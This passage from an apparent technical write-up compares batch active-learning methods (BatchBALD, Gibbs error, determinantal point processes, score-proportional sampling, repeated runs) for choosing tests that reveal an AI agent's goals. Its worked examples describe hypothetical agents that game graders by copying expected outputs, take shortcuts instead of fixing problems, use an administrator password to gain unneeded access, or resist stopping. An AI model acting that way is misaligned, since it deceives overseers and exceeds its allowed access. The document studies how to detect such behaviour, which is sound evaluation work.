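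The guarantee also weakens when tests differ in cost, because it assumes that every test takes up one place in the batch. A long coding task might cost a hundred times as much as a short conversation, and a greedy rule that ignores cost can spend the whole budget on one expensive test. The joint information of a set of tests remains submodular whatever the tests cost, although Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025) warn in *ConBatch-BAL* that a cost limit may break submodularity.

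One study tested two simple rules on aerial photographs of buildings in Rotterdam, where some buildings could cost more to label than others. The first rule adds the most informative item that fits the remaining budget at each step. The second limits the cost of the next item to the remaining budget divided by the number of places left in the batch. With 30 units for ten tests, the first test could cost at most 3. If it cost 1, the limit for the second would rise to about 3.2. When cost depended on the distance traveled between buildings, both rules reached their accuracy targets in fewer rounds than random selection.

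### The cost of calculating joint information

Most of the computation goes into the entropy of the combined outcomes, which requires the probability of every combination. Ten yes/no tests have a manageable 1,024 combinations, but ten tests with five outcomes each have about 9.8 million. The noise terms require only one number per test.

When the evaluator considers a tenth test, the greedy procedure's working table already holds the products for the first nine, so each new entry takes only one multiplication. With 20 goal hypotheses and a pool of 500 tests, choosing the tenth yes/no test takes about 10 million multiplications, which a laptop does almost instantly. With five outcomes per test, it takes about 98 billion, which is slow but feasible.

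For larger batches, Kirsch and colleagues estimate the entropy from 10,000 randomly drawn combinations of the earlier outcomes instead of listing every combination. In their experiments, exact calculation was faster for roughly the first four images in a batch, and they sampled after that.

They put the total cost of their method in proportion to

k × c × min(cᵏ, m) × N × n,

for k tests in the batch, c outcomes per test, m sampled combinations, N tests in the pool and n hypotheses. For ten five-outcome tests from a pool of 500, with 20 hypotheses and 10,000 samples, this comes to 5 billion operations. Their formula for checking every possible batch exactly, cᵏ × Nᵏ × n, comes to about 2 × 10³⁵. Top-k selection, at (k + n) × N, needs only 15,000.

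The number of hypotheses also limits joint information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the hypothesis set. That entropy is 2 bits in the running example and 4.3 bits for 20 equally likely hypotheses. In image classification, the hypotheses are all the possible settings of a neural network's weights. There are too many to list, so BatchBALD uses a random sample. The estimate is calculated as if the n sampled hypotheses were the only possibilities, so it cannot exceed log₂ n bits.

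Two of the BatchBALD experiments used ten sampled hypotheses, which capped the estimate of joint information at 3.3 bits. The label of a single digit image can carry that much. Once an estimate nears its cap, every remaining candidate appears to add almost nothing, so the choice between them is nearly arbitrary.

Sampling too few hypotheses makes the estimated probabilities wrong even below the cap. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) describes a classifier with many independent, uncertain weights and a batch whose items each depend on a different weight. For ten yes/no items, all 1,024 combinations of labels are equally likely. But each sampled classifier strongly favors just one combination, so a sample much smaller than 1,024 gives most combinations an estimated probability near zero. The number of samples needed doubles with each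 added item.

Their solution uses the chain rule. They draw a set of imaginary labels for the pool, update the classifier as if the labels in the batch so far were real, and score every remaining candidate. They repeat this for ten sets of imaginary labels and add the candidate with the best average score to the batch. This avoids computing the probability of a long combination of labels. An evaluator could do the same with goal hypotheses by imagining outcomes for the tests in the batch, updating their probabilities with Bayes' rule and recalculating the scores.

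An evaluator with a short, explicit list of hypotheses will rarely need either kind of sampling, but one with many hypotheses might. Ten independent yes/no questions about an agent's goal would make 1,024 hypotheses, and the table for a batch that covered all ten questions would have to include every hypothesis.

### How BatchBALD performed

The main evidence for choosing batches jointly comes from experiments by Kirsch and colleagues in 2019. In each, a neural network learned to classify images from a small set of labeled examples. The method then chose a batch of unlabeled images, the network received their labels, and training started again. Kirsch and colleagues measured how many labels the network needed to reach a given accuracy and reported the median of six runs.

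Repeated MNIST, the set of handwritten digits with copies of each image, shows the effect of redundancy most directly. The team varied the number of copies and recorded how many labels each method needed to reach 90% accuracy with batches of ten:

| Extra copies of each image | BatchBALD | Top-k selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 100 | 160 |
| 2 | 100 | 280 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 |

The copies made no difference to BatchBALD, but top-k selection needed 2.5 times as many labels with four extra copies as with none.

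The ordinary MNIST set has no deliberate copies, and BatchBALD's advantage was smaller there. It needed 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, while top-k selection needed 120. To reach 95%, BatchBALD needed 200 and top-k selection needed 250. At the 90% target, the middle half of the runs took 70 to 110 labels with BatchBALD and 120 to 170 with top-k selection. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference looks reliable even with only six runs.

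Top-k selection performed substantially worse as batches grew from one image to 40. BatchBALD did as well with batches of ten as with batches of five, and only slightly worse with 40, which the paper attributes to possible noise in the estimate. With batches of ten, it nearly matched choosing one image at a time and took much less total time.

On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of digits and letters, top-k selection did not beat random selection with batches of five, and BatchBALD beat both. BatchBALD also spread its choices more evenly over the classes, while top-k selection neglected several.

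The last experiment used CINIC-10, a set of photographs from two sources, and a network already trained on other photographs. BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 that top-k selection needed.

The savings therefore depended heavily on how repetitive the pool was, and pools of generated agent tests may well resemble Repeated MNIST more than CINIC-10. But the size of the savings does not carry over to agent evaluation, because these experiments measured a classifier's accuracy over many batches with retraining in between, whereas an evaluator wants to identify one hypothesis, perhaps from a single batch.

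### Later comparisons

BatchBALD is still a common point of reference. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025), a paper on predicting when an event will happen to a patient, describes it as one of the leading algorithms in the literature. Direct comparisons have been less favorable to it.

Hu and Mussmann compared BatchBALD with other methods on 11 datasets of images, text and tables, using a simple classifier and ten runs per setting. BatchBALD was too slow for batches of 20, as it had not finished choosing its first batch in the time their own method took to complete all ten rounds. With batches of ten, BatchBALD was statistically tied with the best Bayesian method in 51% of comparisons. Top-k selection by the same kind of score was tied in 33%, and their method tied or won in more than 99%.

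Choosing jointly helped, but top-k selection with a different score tied with the best in 68% of comparisons, which suggests that the choice of score mattered more than joint selection. The figures are not strictly comparable, because those for BatchBALD cover only batches of ten.

EPIG (expected predictive information gain) measures information about the labels of a chosen set of other items, whereas BALD and BatchBALD measure information about the classifier's weights. Many facts about the weights have little effect on the predictions that matter, so using labels to learn those facts is wasteful.

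Agent evaluators face a similar choice. If two goal hypotheses predict the same behavior in every situation the agent will meet in deployment, there may be little reason to run tests that distinguish them. If the evaluator cares only about the stopping question, Test A is useless and the best pair is B and B′, which gives 0.742 bits about that question. The greedy procedure also works for these narrower aims, as long as the evaluator calculates information about the relevant question rather than about the full list of hypotheses.

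Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2024), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, compared BatchBALD with their own criterion on CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, using batches of 1, 10 and 50. Their criterion was slightly more accurate when images were chosen one at a time. For larger batches it was more accurate and much faster, because its computation grows with the square of the batch size and it never lists combinations of outcomes. They attribute BatchBALD's weakness to a tendency to pick similar points where the labels are noisy, but this is disputed. The evidence comes from one dataset, one small network and five runs.

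Both studies involved choosing training data for classifiers with far too many possible weight settings to list. An evaluator with 20 hypotheses and an exact table has much less trouble with slow calculation and poor estimates of joint probabilities. Joint information is then the right measure of how much the evaluator learns about the hypotheses from a batch, and any weakness is more likely to come from the probabilities in the table.

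### Batch-mode Gibbs error

Other criteria also judge a batch as a whole. One of them comes from Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Probabilistic Hypotheses Using the Maximum Gibbs Error Criterion*. The *Gibbs error* of a batch is

1 − Σ p(y)²,

where the sum runs over all combinations of outcomes and p(y) is the probability of a combination, averaged over the hypotheses. Suppose someone draws one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and uses it to guess the results of every test in the batch. The Gibbs error is the chance that at least one guess is wrong.

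A and B have four equally likely combinations of outcomes, so their Gibbs error is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. For A and A′, the two combinations in which the runs agree have a probability of 0.4525 each and the other two have 0.0475 each, so the Gibbs error is 0.586. A and B therefore score higher, as they do on joint information. When each hypothesis predicts the outcomes with certainty, the Gibbs error is the share of the probability across hypotheses that we expect the results to rule out. Without noise, A and B would always leave one hypothesis out of four, ruling out 0.75 of the probability.

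Gibbs error is attractive because its guarantees extend to adaptive selection. Nguyen and colleagues build each batch greedily, as BatchBALD does, and prove that a single batch reaches at least 63% of the best batch's Gibbs error. They prove the same guarantee, relative to the best adaptive plan, for choosing one test at a time based on earlier outcomes. For several batches in a row, the guarantee falls to about 47% of the best plan with the same number and size of batches, because both the contents of each batch and the sequence of batches are approximations.

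On seven tasks of sorting newsgroup messages into two topics, the method's average score for accuracy over the course of learning was 93.00 out of 100 with batches of ten. Random selection with the same classifier scored 83.39. Choosing the messages whose labels were least certain, without accounting for overlap, scored 92.75. Joint selection therefore added only a quarter of a point on these tasks, and the gap was the same with batches of 20.

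The Gibbs error has a serious flaw for tests of an agent's goals because it has no noise term. In the vaguely worded task discussed earlier, the agent behaves one way or the other with probability one half whatever its goal, yet the task has a Gibbs error of 0.5, the same as A and B. Once A and B are in the batch, adding A′ would raise the Gibbs error to 0.793, adding B′ to 0.824, and adding the vague task to 0.875, so the vague task would be chosen third even though it is useless.

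This is because Nguyen and colleagues wanted to reduce uncertainty about the labels of the remaining messages, and someone still has to find out the noisy ones. An evaluator who wants to know the agent's goal learns nothing from a test whose result is random whatever that goal is. The Gibbs error is therefore a reasonable substitute for joint information only when nearly all the entries in the response profiles are close to 0 or 1.

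## Choosing a batch by score and dissimilarity

Joint information and the Gibbs error both require the probability of every combination of outcomes. Another family of methods needs less computation because it avoids these combinations. The evaluator scores each test alone, as in top-k selection, measures how similar each pair of tests is, and then searches for a batch of high-scoring tests that differ from one another.

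Similarity here ranges from 0, for tests with nothing in common, to 1, for the same test. An evaluator could calculate it from the wording of the scenarios or from the response profiles, and the two measures can differ widely. To illustrate the methods, suppose the copies of A have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, as do B and B′, and every version of A has a similarity of 0.1 to every version of B.

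### Penalties, groups and elimination

The simplest method builds the batch one test at a time and each time adds the test with the highest value of

score − λ × (highest similarity to a test already in the batch).

The evaluator chooses λ, the penalty in bits for complete similarity. With λ = 0.5 and A already in the batch, A′ scores 0.714 − 0.490 = 0.224 after the penalty and B scores 0.531 − 0.050 = 0.481, so the evaluator adds B next. Any λ above 0.21 leads to the same choice.

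Setting λ too high causes a different mistake. The vaguely worded task scores zero because its outcome is random whatever the agent's goal. If its text resembles neither A nor B, it gets no penalty and stays at zero for every λ. When λ exceeds 0.73, the penalized scores of A′ and B′ both fall below zero after A and B are chosen, so the useless task becomes the third pick. Similarity has no natural conversion into bits, so the evaluator has to guess λ or tune it on earlier batches.

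In the study of robot reward functions described earlier, Biyik and colleagues present two methods that don't use λ. *Medoid selection* keeps the 200 highest-scoring queries, divides them into one group per place in the batch, and takes the medoid of each group, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. It uses the medoid instead of the group's average point because there may be no real query at that point. In the running example, a batch of two would take one query from {A, A′, A″} and one from {B, B′}. A variant considers only queries on the outer boundary of the set, which pushes the chosen ones further apart.

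Medoid selection uses scores only for the first cut, whereas *successive elimination* keeps using them. It finds the two most similar queries still in the set, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until only the batch is left. For a batch of two, this again gives one version of A and one of B. For a batch of three, the result depends on which copies are closest together. If the versions of A are closest, the method removes two of them and the batch is A, B and B′.

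Neither method can remove a useless test that has no close neighbors. With three places in the batch, the vague task would form its own group in medoid selection, and in successive elimination it would never be in the closest pair. The first cut by score keeps such tests out.

### Determinantal point processes

A DPP combines score and similarity in a single formula. The evaluator fills in a square table L, called the kernel, with one row and one column for each test:

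L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j,

where q_i is the score of test i and S_ij is the similarity between tests i and j, with S_ii = 1. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its tests. For two tests, that determinant is

L_ii L_jj − L_ij² = q_i² q_j² (1 − S_ij²).

The first factors reward high scores, and the last one shrinks toward zero as the tests become alike.

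| Batch | Similarity | Determinant | Joint information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.880 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.142 | 1.245 |
| B and B′ | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.742 |

The pair A and B is therefore about 14 times as likely as the pair A and A′. This DPP draws one of ten possible pairs, and the pair it draws covers both the target question and the stopping question 96% of the time. Drawing two tests uniformly at random covers both questions 60% of the time, and top-k selection never does.

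*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) explains the determinant as a squared volume. Each test is an arrow whose length is its score, and the similarity of two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two arrows span a parallelogram. A and A′ are 11 degrees apart and span an area of 0.101, while A and B are 84 degrees apart and span an area of 0.377. The squares of these areas are the determinants in the table. A third arrow turns the parallelogram into a solid, which has almost no volume if that arrow lies close to the plane of the first two.

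The balance between score and diversity depends on an exponent. The full kernel is

L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) S_ij q_j^(γ/α),

where α is a second exponent, applied to the volume, that makes diverse sets more probable still, and γ controls the weight of the scores. With γ = 0 the scores drop out and only diversity counts. With a score exponent above 5.4, A and A′ would be more probable than A and B, and the DPP would end up with the same batch as top-k selection.

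An evaluator usually wants the most probable batch rather than a random draw. No fast method is known for finding it exactly, so Biyik and colleagues add tests greedily, each time choosing the one that gives the largest determinant. This search has a much weaker guarantee than the 63% one for joint information, since its determinant can fall short of the best one by a factor that grows faster than exponentially with the batch size. They also devised a slower algorithm with a better guarantee. In 100 trials with 200 random queries each, it found a batch at least as good as the greedy one 93% of the time for batches of three and 97% of the time for batches of twenty. They still used the greedy search in their experiments because the slower algorithm takes too long for large batches.

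In the running example, greedy search with a DPP picks a less informative third test than conditional greedy selection does. After A and B, adding A′ gives a determinant of 0.0029 and adding B′ gives 0.0016, so the DPP search picks A′, which brings the joint information to 1.411 bits. Conditional greedy selection picks B′, which brings it to 1.456 bits. Both copies have the same similarity to a test already in the batch, so the DPP search picks the one with the higher score. It can't account for the greater uncertainty remaining on the stopping question because it uses only scores and similarities.

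### The width of the similarity measure

When the evaluator has distances between tests instead of similarities, a common conversion is

S_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²),

where d_ij is the distance and σ, the width, sets how far apart two tests must be to count as different. To see its effect, take the width that produces the similarities of 0.98 and 0.1 as the unit. Add a test W to the pool that scores only 0.25 bits but lies 2.5 times as far from A as B does.

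| Width | Similarity of A and A′ | Similarity of A and B | Determinant, A and A′ | Determinant, A and B | Determinant, A and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.00 | **0.165** | 0.144 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.010 | **0.142** | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0065 | **0.0080** |

If the width is too narrow, even near-copies count as different and the method reduces to top-k selection. If it is too wide, all candidates look alike and distance outweighs score. At a width of 10, W ranks ahead, although A and W together can give at most 0.964 bits.

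Biyik and colleagues use a rule of thumb to set the width σ instead of tuning it. They imagine scattering one random point for each place in the batch over a space where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and set σ to the expected distance between the two nearest points. Larger batches therefore get a narrower width. The rule assumes that features share a common scale, which is possible for robot motions but not for the raw text of a scenario.

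### Results on simulated robots

Biyik and colleagues compared their methods in five simulated environments:

- **Fetch**, in which a robot arm reaches for an object near an obstacle
- **Driver**, a two-dimensional driving simulator with one other car
- **Tosser**, in which a robot throws a capsule toward baskets
- **Lunar Lander**, in which a spacecraft tries to land on a pad
- **Swimmer**, a simulated swimming body

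In each environment they built a pool of 500,000 queries from random actions and drew 100 random reward functions, each a set of weights on three to six features of the motion. A simulated user with one of these reward functions answered batches of ten queries without error, though the learning method allowed for noisy answers. Each run had six batches, or nine in Lunar Lander, which has the most features. After each batch the team measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true ones. They compared methods by the area under the resulting learning curve.

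The overall ranking, from best to worst, was the DPP, successive elimination, a direct search for joint information, boundary medoids, medoids and top-k selection. The DPP beat every other method in four environments (p < 0.005). Successive elimination did best in Lunar Lander, the only environment where medoids tied with top-k selection instead of beating it.

The joint search probably never got near the best batch, so its third place does not count against joint information as a criterion. It used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the batch and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes on, and the team stopped it when it had used as much time as the slowest of their own methods. With 200 candidates, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten. The study gives strong evidence against top-k selection, but it left out conditional greedy selection, the obvious rival, so it gives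 no evidence on whether a DPP beats BatchBALD.

The batch methods took about 3 seconds to generate each query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for a method that designs queries one at a time. In Fetch, the one-at-a-time method could not produce queries in a reasonable time. The paper acknowledges that part of the gap comes from a difference in setup, since the slow method searched a continuous space of motions while the batch methods picked from a ready-made pool. The time saved matters when a person is waiting for the next question, but it hardly matters to an evaluator whose rollouts take minutes or hours.

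The team also tried successive elimination, with an older score, on ten people who each answered 150 queries in each of two environments. About 70 queries were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 were enough for the throwing task. Two of the ten people accepted some collisions, one to avoid leaving the road and the other to keep up speed. So the method can learn unusual preferences from noisy human answers, but the study had no comparison group.

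### What the first cut can remove

All of these batch methods started from the 200 highest-scoring queries in the pool. That step is top-k selection with a large k, and it can cancel the benefit of the later steps.

Suppose a generator has written 500 agent tests: 240 variants of A with scores near 0.714, 40 variants of B with scores near 0.531, and 220 tests with lower scores. If only the 200 highest-scoring tests are kept, all of them are variants of A. Medoids, successive elimination and the DPP would then diversify the batch only among 200 versions of the same test. The batch would contain no test of the stopping question, whatever its size.

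The robot pool was probably less exposed to this, since its queries varied continuously along several features and the top 200 could still point in different directions. Pools of generated scenarios lack this variety because they contain families of variants. An evaluator with 500 tests can skip the cut, because the kernel has only about 125,000 distinct entries. If the pool is too large for that, it is safer to drop only the tests that score close to zero, or to take the best few from each scenario family.

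### Sampling in proportion to score

*PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) proposes drawing the batch at random, with each item's chance proportional to its score raised to a power β. This requires no similarity measure. At β = 0 it is uniform random selection, and as β grows it approaches top-k selection.

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, justify the random draw by arguing that scores go out of date. When they trained a digit classifier one image at a time, the ranking of the images with the top 1% of scores tended to reverse after about 50 new labels, because the classifier had by then seen similar images. Current scores are therefore a noisy guide to later ones, which is why the method draws at random. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each score and takes the k highest results, which needs one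 extra line of code.

The random draw took 0.2 seconds to choose 100 images from 10,000, compared with 82 seconds for BADGE, a method based on clustering, and nearly an hour and a half for BatchBALD. On Repeated MNIST with four copies of each image, the random draw clearly beat top-k selection and did about as well as BatchBALD, and it beat BatchBALD once β was tuned. On traffic-camera photographs, in batches of 100, it matched BADGE and was far ahead of random selection, though that comparison had only three runs. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper, claims that the random draw can match BatchBALD and BADGE with orders of magnitude less computation, and asks when the slower methods are worth using.

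The method does poorly in the running example. With β = 1, a batch of two covers both questions 55% of the time, slightly less often than a batch drawn with equal chances, because A's variants have higher scores and so are more likely to be drawn. With β = 8, the tuned value on Repeated MNIST, it covers both 14% of the time. In the pool of thirty variants of A and five of B, a batch of ten at β = 1 would include at least one variant of B about 75% of the time. That is much better than top-k selection, which would include none, but worse than a random draw with equal chances, which would include at least one 84% of the time.

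The difference probably comes from the pool. Repeated MNIST contains tens of thousands of distinct images, so a random draw rarely picks two copies of the same image. But a pool of agent tests may contain hundreds of scenarios that test only a handful of distinctions. Random sampling is a sensible default when the only alternative is top-k selection, or when the scores are too rough to support a more precise method.

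### Where to measure similarity

Every method except random sampling depends on a similarity measure, and the easiest one to get is textual. A language model can convert each scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with related meanings. The methods above will run with this measure, but the quality of the batch depends on whether tests with similar texts also distinguish the same hypotheses.

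Two tests can read very differently and still have the same response profile. In test A, an agent writes programs for a faulty grader. In another test, a help-desk agent's supervisor counts a ticket as solved when the agent ticks a box, and the evaluator records whether the agent fixes the customer's problem or just ticks the box. An agent that wants to help the user would do the work in both tests, and one that wants a good record would take the shortcut in both.

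Suppose two coding tasks have the same instructions and files, except for one phrase. A file left in the working folder contains the program's expected outputs in the first task and an administrator's password in the second. An agent that copies the outputs satisfies the grader without doing the work, so the first task is relevant to the target question. An agent that uses the password gains access it doesn't need, so the second is relevant to the stopping question. The two tasks have the same profiles as A and B, respectively.

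A diversity method with the wrong similarity measure can favor redundant tests. Suppose a text embedding gives the two coding tasks (the outputs task and the password task) a similarity of 0.98, and gives the outputs task and the help-desk test a similarity of 0.1. The DPP's determinant is then 0.006 for the two coding tasks and 0.257 for the outputs task with the help-desk test. This makes the DPP about 45 times as likely to choose the outputs task with the help-desk test, although that pair is redundant and the two coding tasks are complementary. An evaluator who runs the redundant pair gets 0.880 bits instead of 1.245.

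A single detail can decide the right behavior in real agent tests too. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests of whether customer-service agents follow their policies. One banking agent may change an account only after the customer has correctly given two of four personal details. A customer who asks for a higher cash-machine limit and gives a date of birth and a phone number should get the increase, but one who gives only the date of birth should not. The tool creates such variants with instructions such as leaving out one required input. In four domains, the altered tests covered 13 to 46 policy boundaries that the plain tests had missed. These tests check rule-following, but a filter on text similarity could remove variants of this kind from a pool of goal tests.

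Rewording can also matter, though the effect looks smaller. *AgentDiff* (2026) reports that paraphrases and synonyms left an agent's first action stable but changed its reasoning from the second step onward, and did so more than layout changes. The experiment compared reasoning and trajectories, so it does not show how often a paraphrase would change the result when an evaluator records only a few possible outcomes.

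### How well text predicts responses

Questionnaires allow a large-scale check of whether similar wording predicts similar answers, since psychologists have both the text of the items and many people's answers. *semanticfa* (2026) makes this comparison for a 50-item personality inventory with 874,434 respondents. Across all 1,225 pairs of items, the correlation between text similarity and answer similarity was 0.46, so text similarity explains some of the variation in answer similarity but leaves most of it unexplained.

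The embeddings did worst on pairs of items that measure the same trait in reverse, like "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". Such pairs get systematically opposite answers, but the embeddings rated them about as similar as items on unrelated traits. Two tests with exactly opposite profiles give an evaluator the same information.

Several teams have compared text with responses directly in machine-learning benchmarks. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) wanted to rank audio models using a small part of a 16,000-item benchmark. They grouped the items, took one from each group, and checked how well scores on this subset correlated with scores on the whole benchmark. They tried grouping items by the scores that twelve other models had received on them, by text embeddings, and by a combination that also included features of the sound.

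| Items in the subset | Other models' scores | Text embeddings | Combination | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.797 | 0.466 | 0.651 | 0.559 |
| 20 | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.831 | 0.718 |
| 50 | 0.907 | 0.877 | 0.934 | 0.856 |
| 200 | 0.952 | 0.936 | 0.977 | 0.959 |

With ten or twenty items, grouping by text was worse than choosing at random, and grouping by responses was much better. With fifty or more, combining the two did best, so adding text helps when more items are selected. Gan and colleagues also tried top-k selection, taking the items on which models' scores varied most. This did worse than random choice at every size in the table and was the worst of their ten methods at 200 items.

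Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, found the same ordering for text classifiers. They counted two questions as similar when language models that were confident of the right answer to one tended to be confident of the right answer to the other, then chose medoids. With 1 to 30 questions, this ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than random choice or medoids of text embeddings. The responses were also highly repetitive. On six benchmarks, two to seven underlying patterns were enough to reproduce the confidence of all 87 combinations with an average error of about 0.1 or less.

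Both studies aim to estimate a model's overall score, which calls for representative items. Evaluating goals calls for items that discriminate, so the numbers do not transfer. The reason for the advantage probably does transfer, because in both cases an item matters for the response it draws out. Vivek and colleagues warn that the method fails when the models used for selection respond differently from the model under test, and patterns from one older family of models carried over poorly to others. This warning also applies to goals, since a model instructed to play a grader-directed agent may behave unlike a real one.

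There is more evidence that text diversity helps little than that it does harm. In *CIPHER*, Heuillet and Peddiraju (2026) generated several plans for a data-analysis agent and ran some of them in parallel. Picking plans far apart in embedding space improved accuracy by 0.44 percentage points over a random pick, and picking one per cluster improved it by 0.15. Generating the plans from several different prompts improved it by 3.36 points. The agents were solving problems, not being tested, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that evaluators may gain more by varying how they generate scenarios than by filtering the texts afterward.

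### Similarity from response profiles

An evaluator who has response profiles can compute similarity from them directly. One good measure is the correlation between two profiles across the hypotheses. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts each test's average from its four entries and correlates the results. The correlation is 1 between A and A′, 0 between A and B, and −0.58 between A and the test with write access to the grader's log.

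Correlation suits a DPP because the determinant for two tests contains S_ij squared, so the sign does not matter. If the evaluator recorded "takes the shortcut" in A′ instead of "does the work", the correlation would flip to −1 and the determinant would stay at zero. A distance between profiles would instead put the reversed test as far from A as possible. The distance used in the robot study has the same problem: swapping the two motions in a query reverses its feature vector but leaves the information unchanged, yet the distance treats the swapped query as very different.

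With correlations as similarities, the determinant is 0.144 for A and B, 0.107 for A and the log test, and 0 for A and A′. The pairs rank in the same order by joint information, at 1.245, 1.114 and 0.880 bits. Because the determinant for A and A′ is 0, this DPP would never repeat a test, which is a drawback when a second run is worthwhile.

But the scores already come from the response profiles, so anyone who can calculate q_i for the kernel has the full table and can quickly calculate joint information for a batch of ten. For a short list of goal hypotheses, there seems little reason to use the approximation. Similarity methods make more sense when the evaluator has only a rough rating of how informative each test looks. Even then, it is better to compare what the tests are meant to distinguish than their scenarios. The evaluator can write a sentence for each test, such as "separates agents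 that want the user's result from agents that want a good record", and embed those sentences. Lin and colleagues do something similar when they choose what to alter next, since their tool selects the policy condition least like those it has already covered.

Textual variety can help reveal behavior that response profiles miss, because profiles cover only the hypotheses on the evaluator's list. Two tests that look redundant for user–stop, user–acquire, grader–stop and grader–acquire might differ sharply for a goal that nobody thought of. Bıyık and colleagues faced a similar problem with classifiers that kept querying boundaries they had already found and missed others. They reserved part of each batch for a second DPP that ignored the scores and spread its picks over the data. An evaluator with twenty places could choose seventeen by joint information and fill the other three with scenarios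 as unlike the rest as possible, watching for behavior that none of the hypotheses predicts.

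## When repeating a test is worth the cost

A second run of an unreliable test can be worth almost as much as the first. The selection methods described so far avoid repeating tests. This is nearly right for test A, which gives a wrong result only one time in twenty, but many tests of agents are less reliable.

### How noise changes the value of a repeat

Suppose test C addresses the target question, as A does, but the task is so hard that agents act against their goal in 30% of runs. A user-directed agent does the work with probability 0.70 and a grader-directed one with probability 0.30. The first run gives 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits and leaves the evaluator only 70% confident of the answer. The probability that the second run agrees with the first is therefore 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58. A 0.58 to 0.42 split has an entropy of 0.981 bits, so after subtracting the noise term of 0.881,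 the second run gives 0.100 bits.

| Chance of a misleading outcome | First run (bits) | Second run (bits) | Share of value kept | Break-even error rate of a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (test A) | 0.714 | 0.167 | 23% | 26% |
| 10% (test B) | 0.531 | 0.211 | 40% | 24% |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.182 | 66% | 25% |
| 30% (test C) | 0.119 | 0.100 | 84% | 32% |

A second run of C gives most of the information the first did, because the first reduced the uncertainty so little. It still gives fewer bits than a second run of A.

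Tests with high error rates need many repeats. The majority verdict from repeated runs of C is wrong 22% of the time after three runs and 5% after fifteen, so fifteen runs of C are about as reliable as one run of A. *Actively Learning Hemimetrics with Applications to Eliciting User Preferences* (2016) describes a procedure that repeats a question and takes the majority answer, with the number of repeats growing in proportion to 1/(0.5 − error rate)². The formula gives infinity at an error rate of one half, which is the rate for the vaguely worded task, so no number of repeats would make that test reliable.

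An evaluator who fixes the number of repeats in advance can choose too few or too many. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) discusses this problem for programs that infer the rules of an unknown system by querying it. Too few repeats can make the program learn noise as a rule, and too many can make it run out of time. Longer queries are also more likely to contain an error, which is probably true of long rollouts too.

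### Another run or a new test

The rule is to choose the test with the highest marginal gain per unit of cost, counting another run of a test already in the batch as a candidate. Conditional greedy selection can apply this rule directly. The published BatchBALD algorithm removes each chosen item from the pool, so it never selects the same item twice, but an evaluator can allow repeats by listing every test in the pool several times.

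When a repeat and a new test use the same resources, an equally noisy test of a question that is still fully open is always worth more, because each further run on the same question adds less. The repeat is worth more only if the new test's error rate is above the break-even rate in the table's last column. For example, a second run of A is worth more than a first test of the stopping question if that test gives the wrong answer more than about 26% of the time.

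Cost can make repeating a test the better choice. Suppose a new scenario for the stopping question is as noisy as C, but writing, checking and running it costs as much as three runs of C. The new scenario would provide 0.119 bits, or 0.040 per unit of cost, compared with 0.100 per unit for another run of C.

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, found a similar threshold for computer simulations with random output, where the aim is to predict the average output accurately over a range of inputs. They prove that repeating an old input is the best next step if the noise at every possible new input is above a certain level. That level depends on how much uncertainty the new input would remove compared with the best repeat. In their example, two noise curves match at the five inputs already tried and differ elsewhere, and the best next step is a repeat under one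 curve and a new input under the other. So the decision depends on the noise at untried inputs as well as the noise already observed, as the break-even rate does.

There is also evidence against repeating tests. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) compares two ways of locating a flat boundary that divides a space in two. One repeats its queries, and the other updates its estimate after every answer and makes a new query. With the same number of queries, the updating method's error was about ten times smaller when there was very little noise and about a thousand times smaller when the noise level was 0.2. Repeating each question until the answer is nearly certain is therefore a poor policy when a slightly different question would give more information.

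That result probably applies only in part here, because an algorithm searching for a boundary can place a new query anywhere, while an evaluator with a short list of hypotheses has only a few distinctions to test. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) similarly notes that repetition suits discrete sets of options because a new point can't be arbitrarily close to an old one. It adds that repetition doesn't solve every problem and that the number of repeats has to be right.

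A determinantal point process (DPP) cannot follow a rule that calls for repeating a test. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) defines a DPP over sets of items drawn without replacement, so the same item cannot appear twice. Listing the test as two separate items does not help, because two copies with a similarity of 1 have a determinant of zero, which means the DPP never selects both.

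Suppose an evaluator has room for two runs and only two tests to choose from, C and Z. Z addresses the stopping question but gives the wrong answer 45% of the time. Running C twice gives 0.219 bits, while running C and Z gives 0.126. The DPP always picks C and Z, because their determinant is tiny but positive and the determinant for running C twice is zero.

### The dispute over noise

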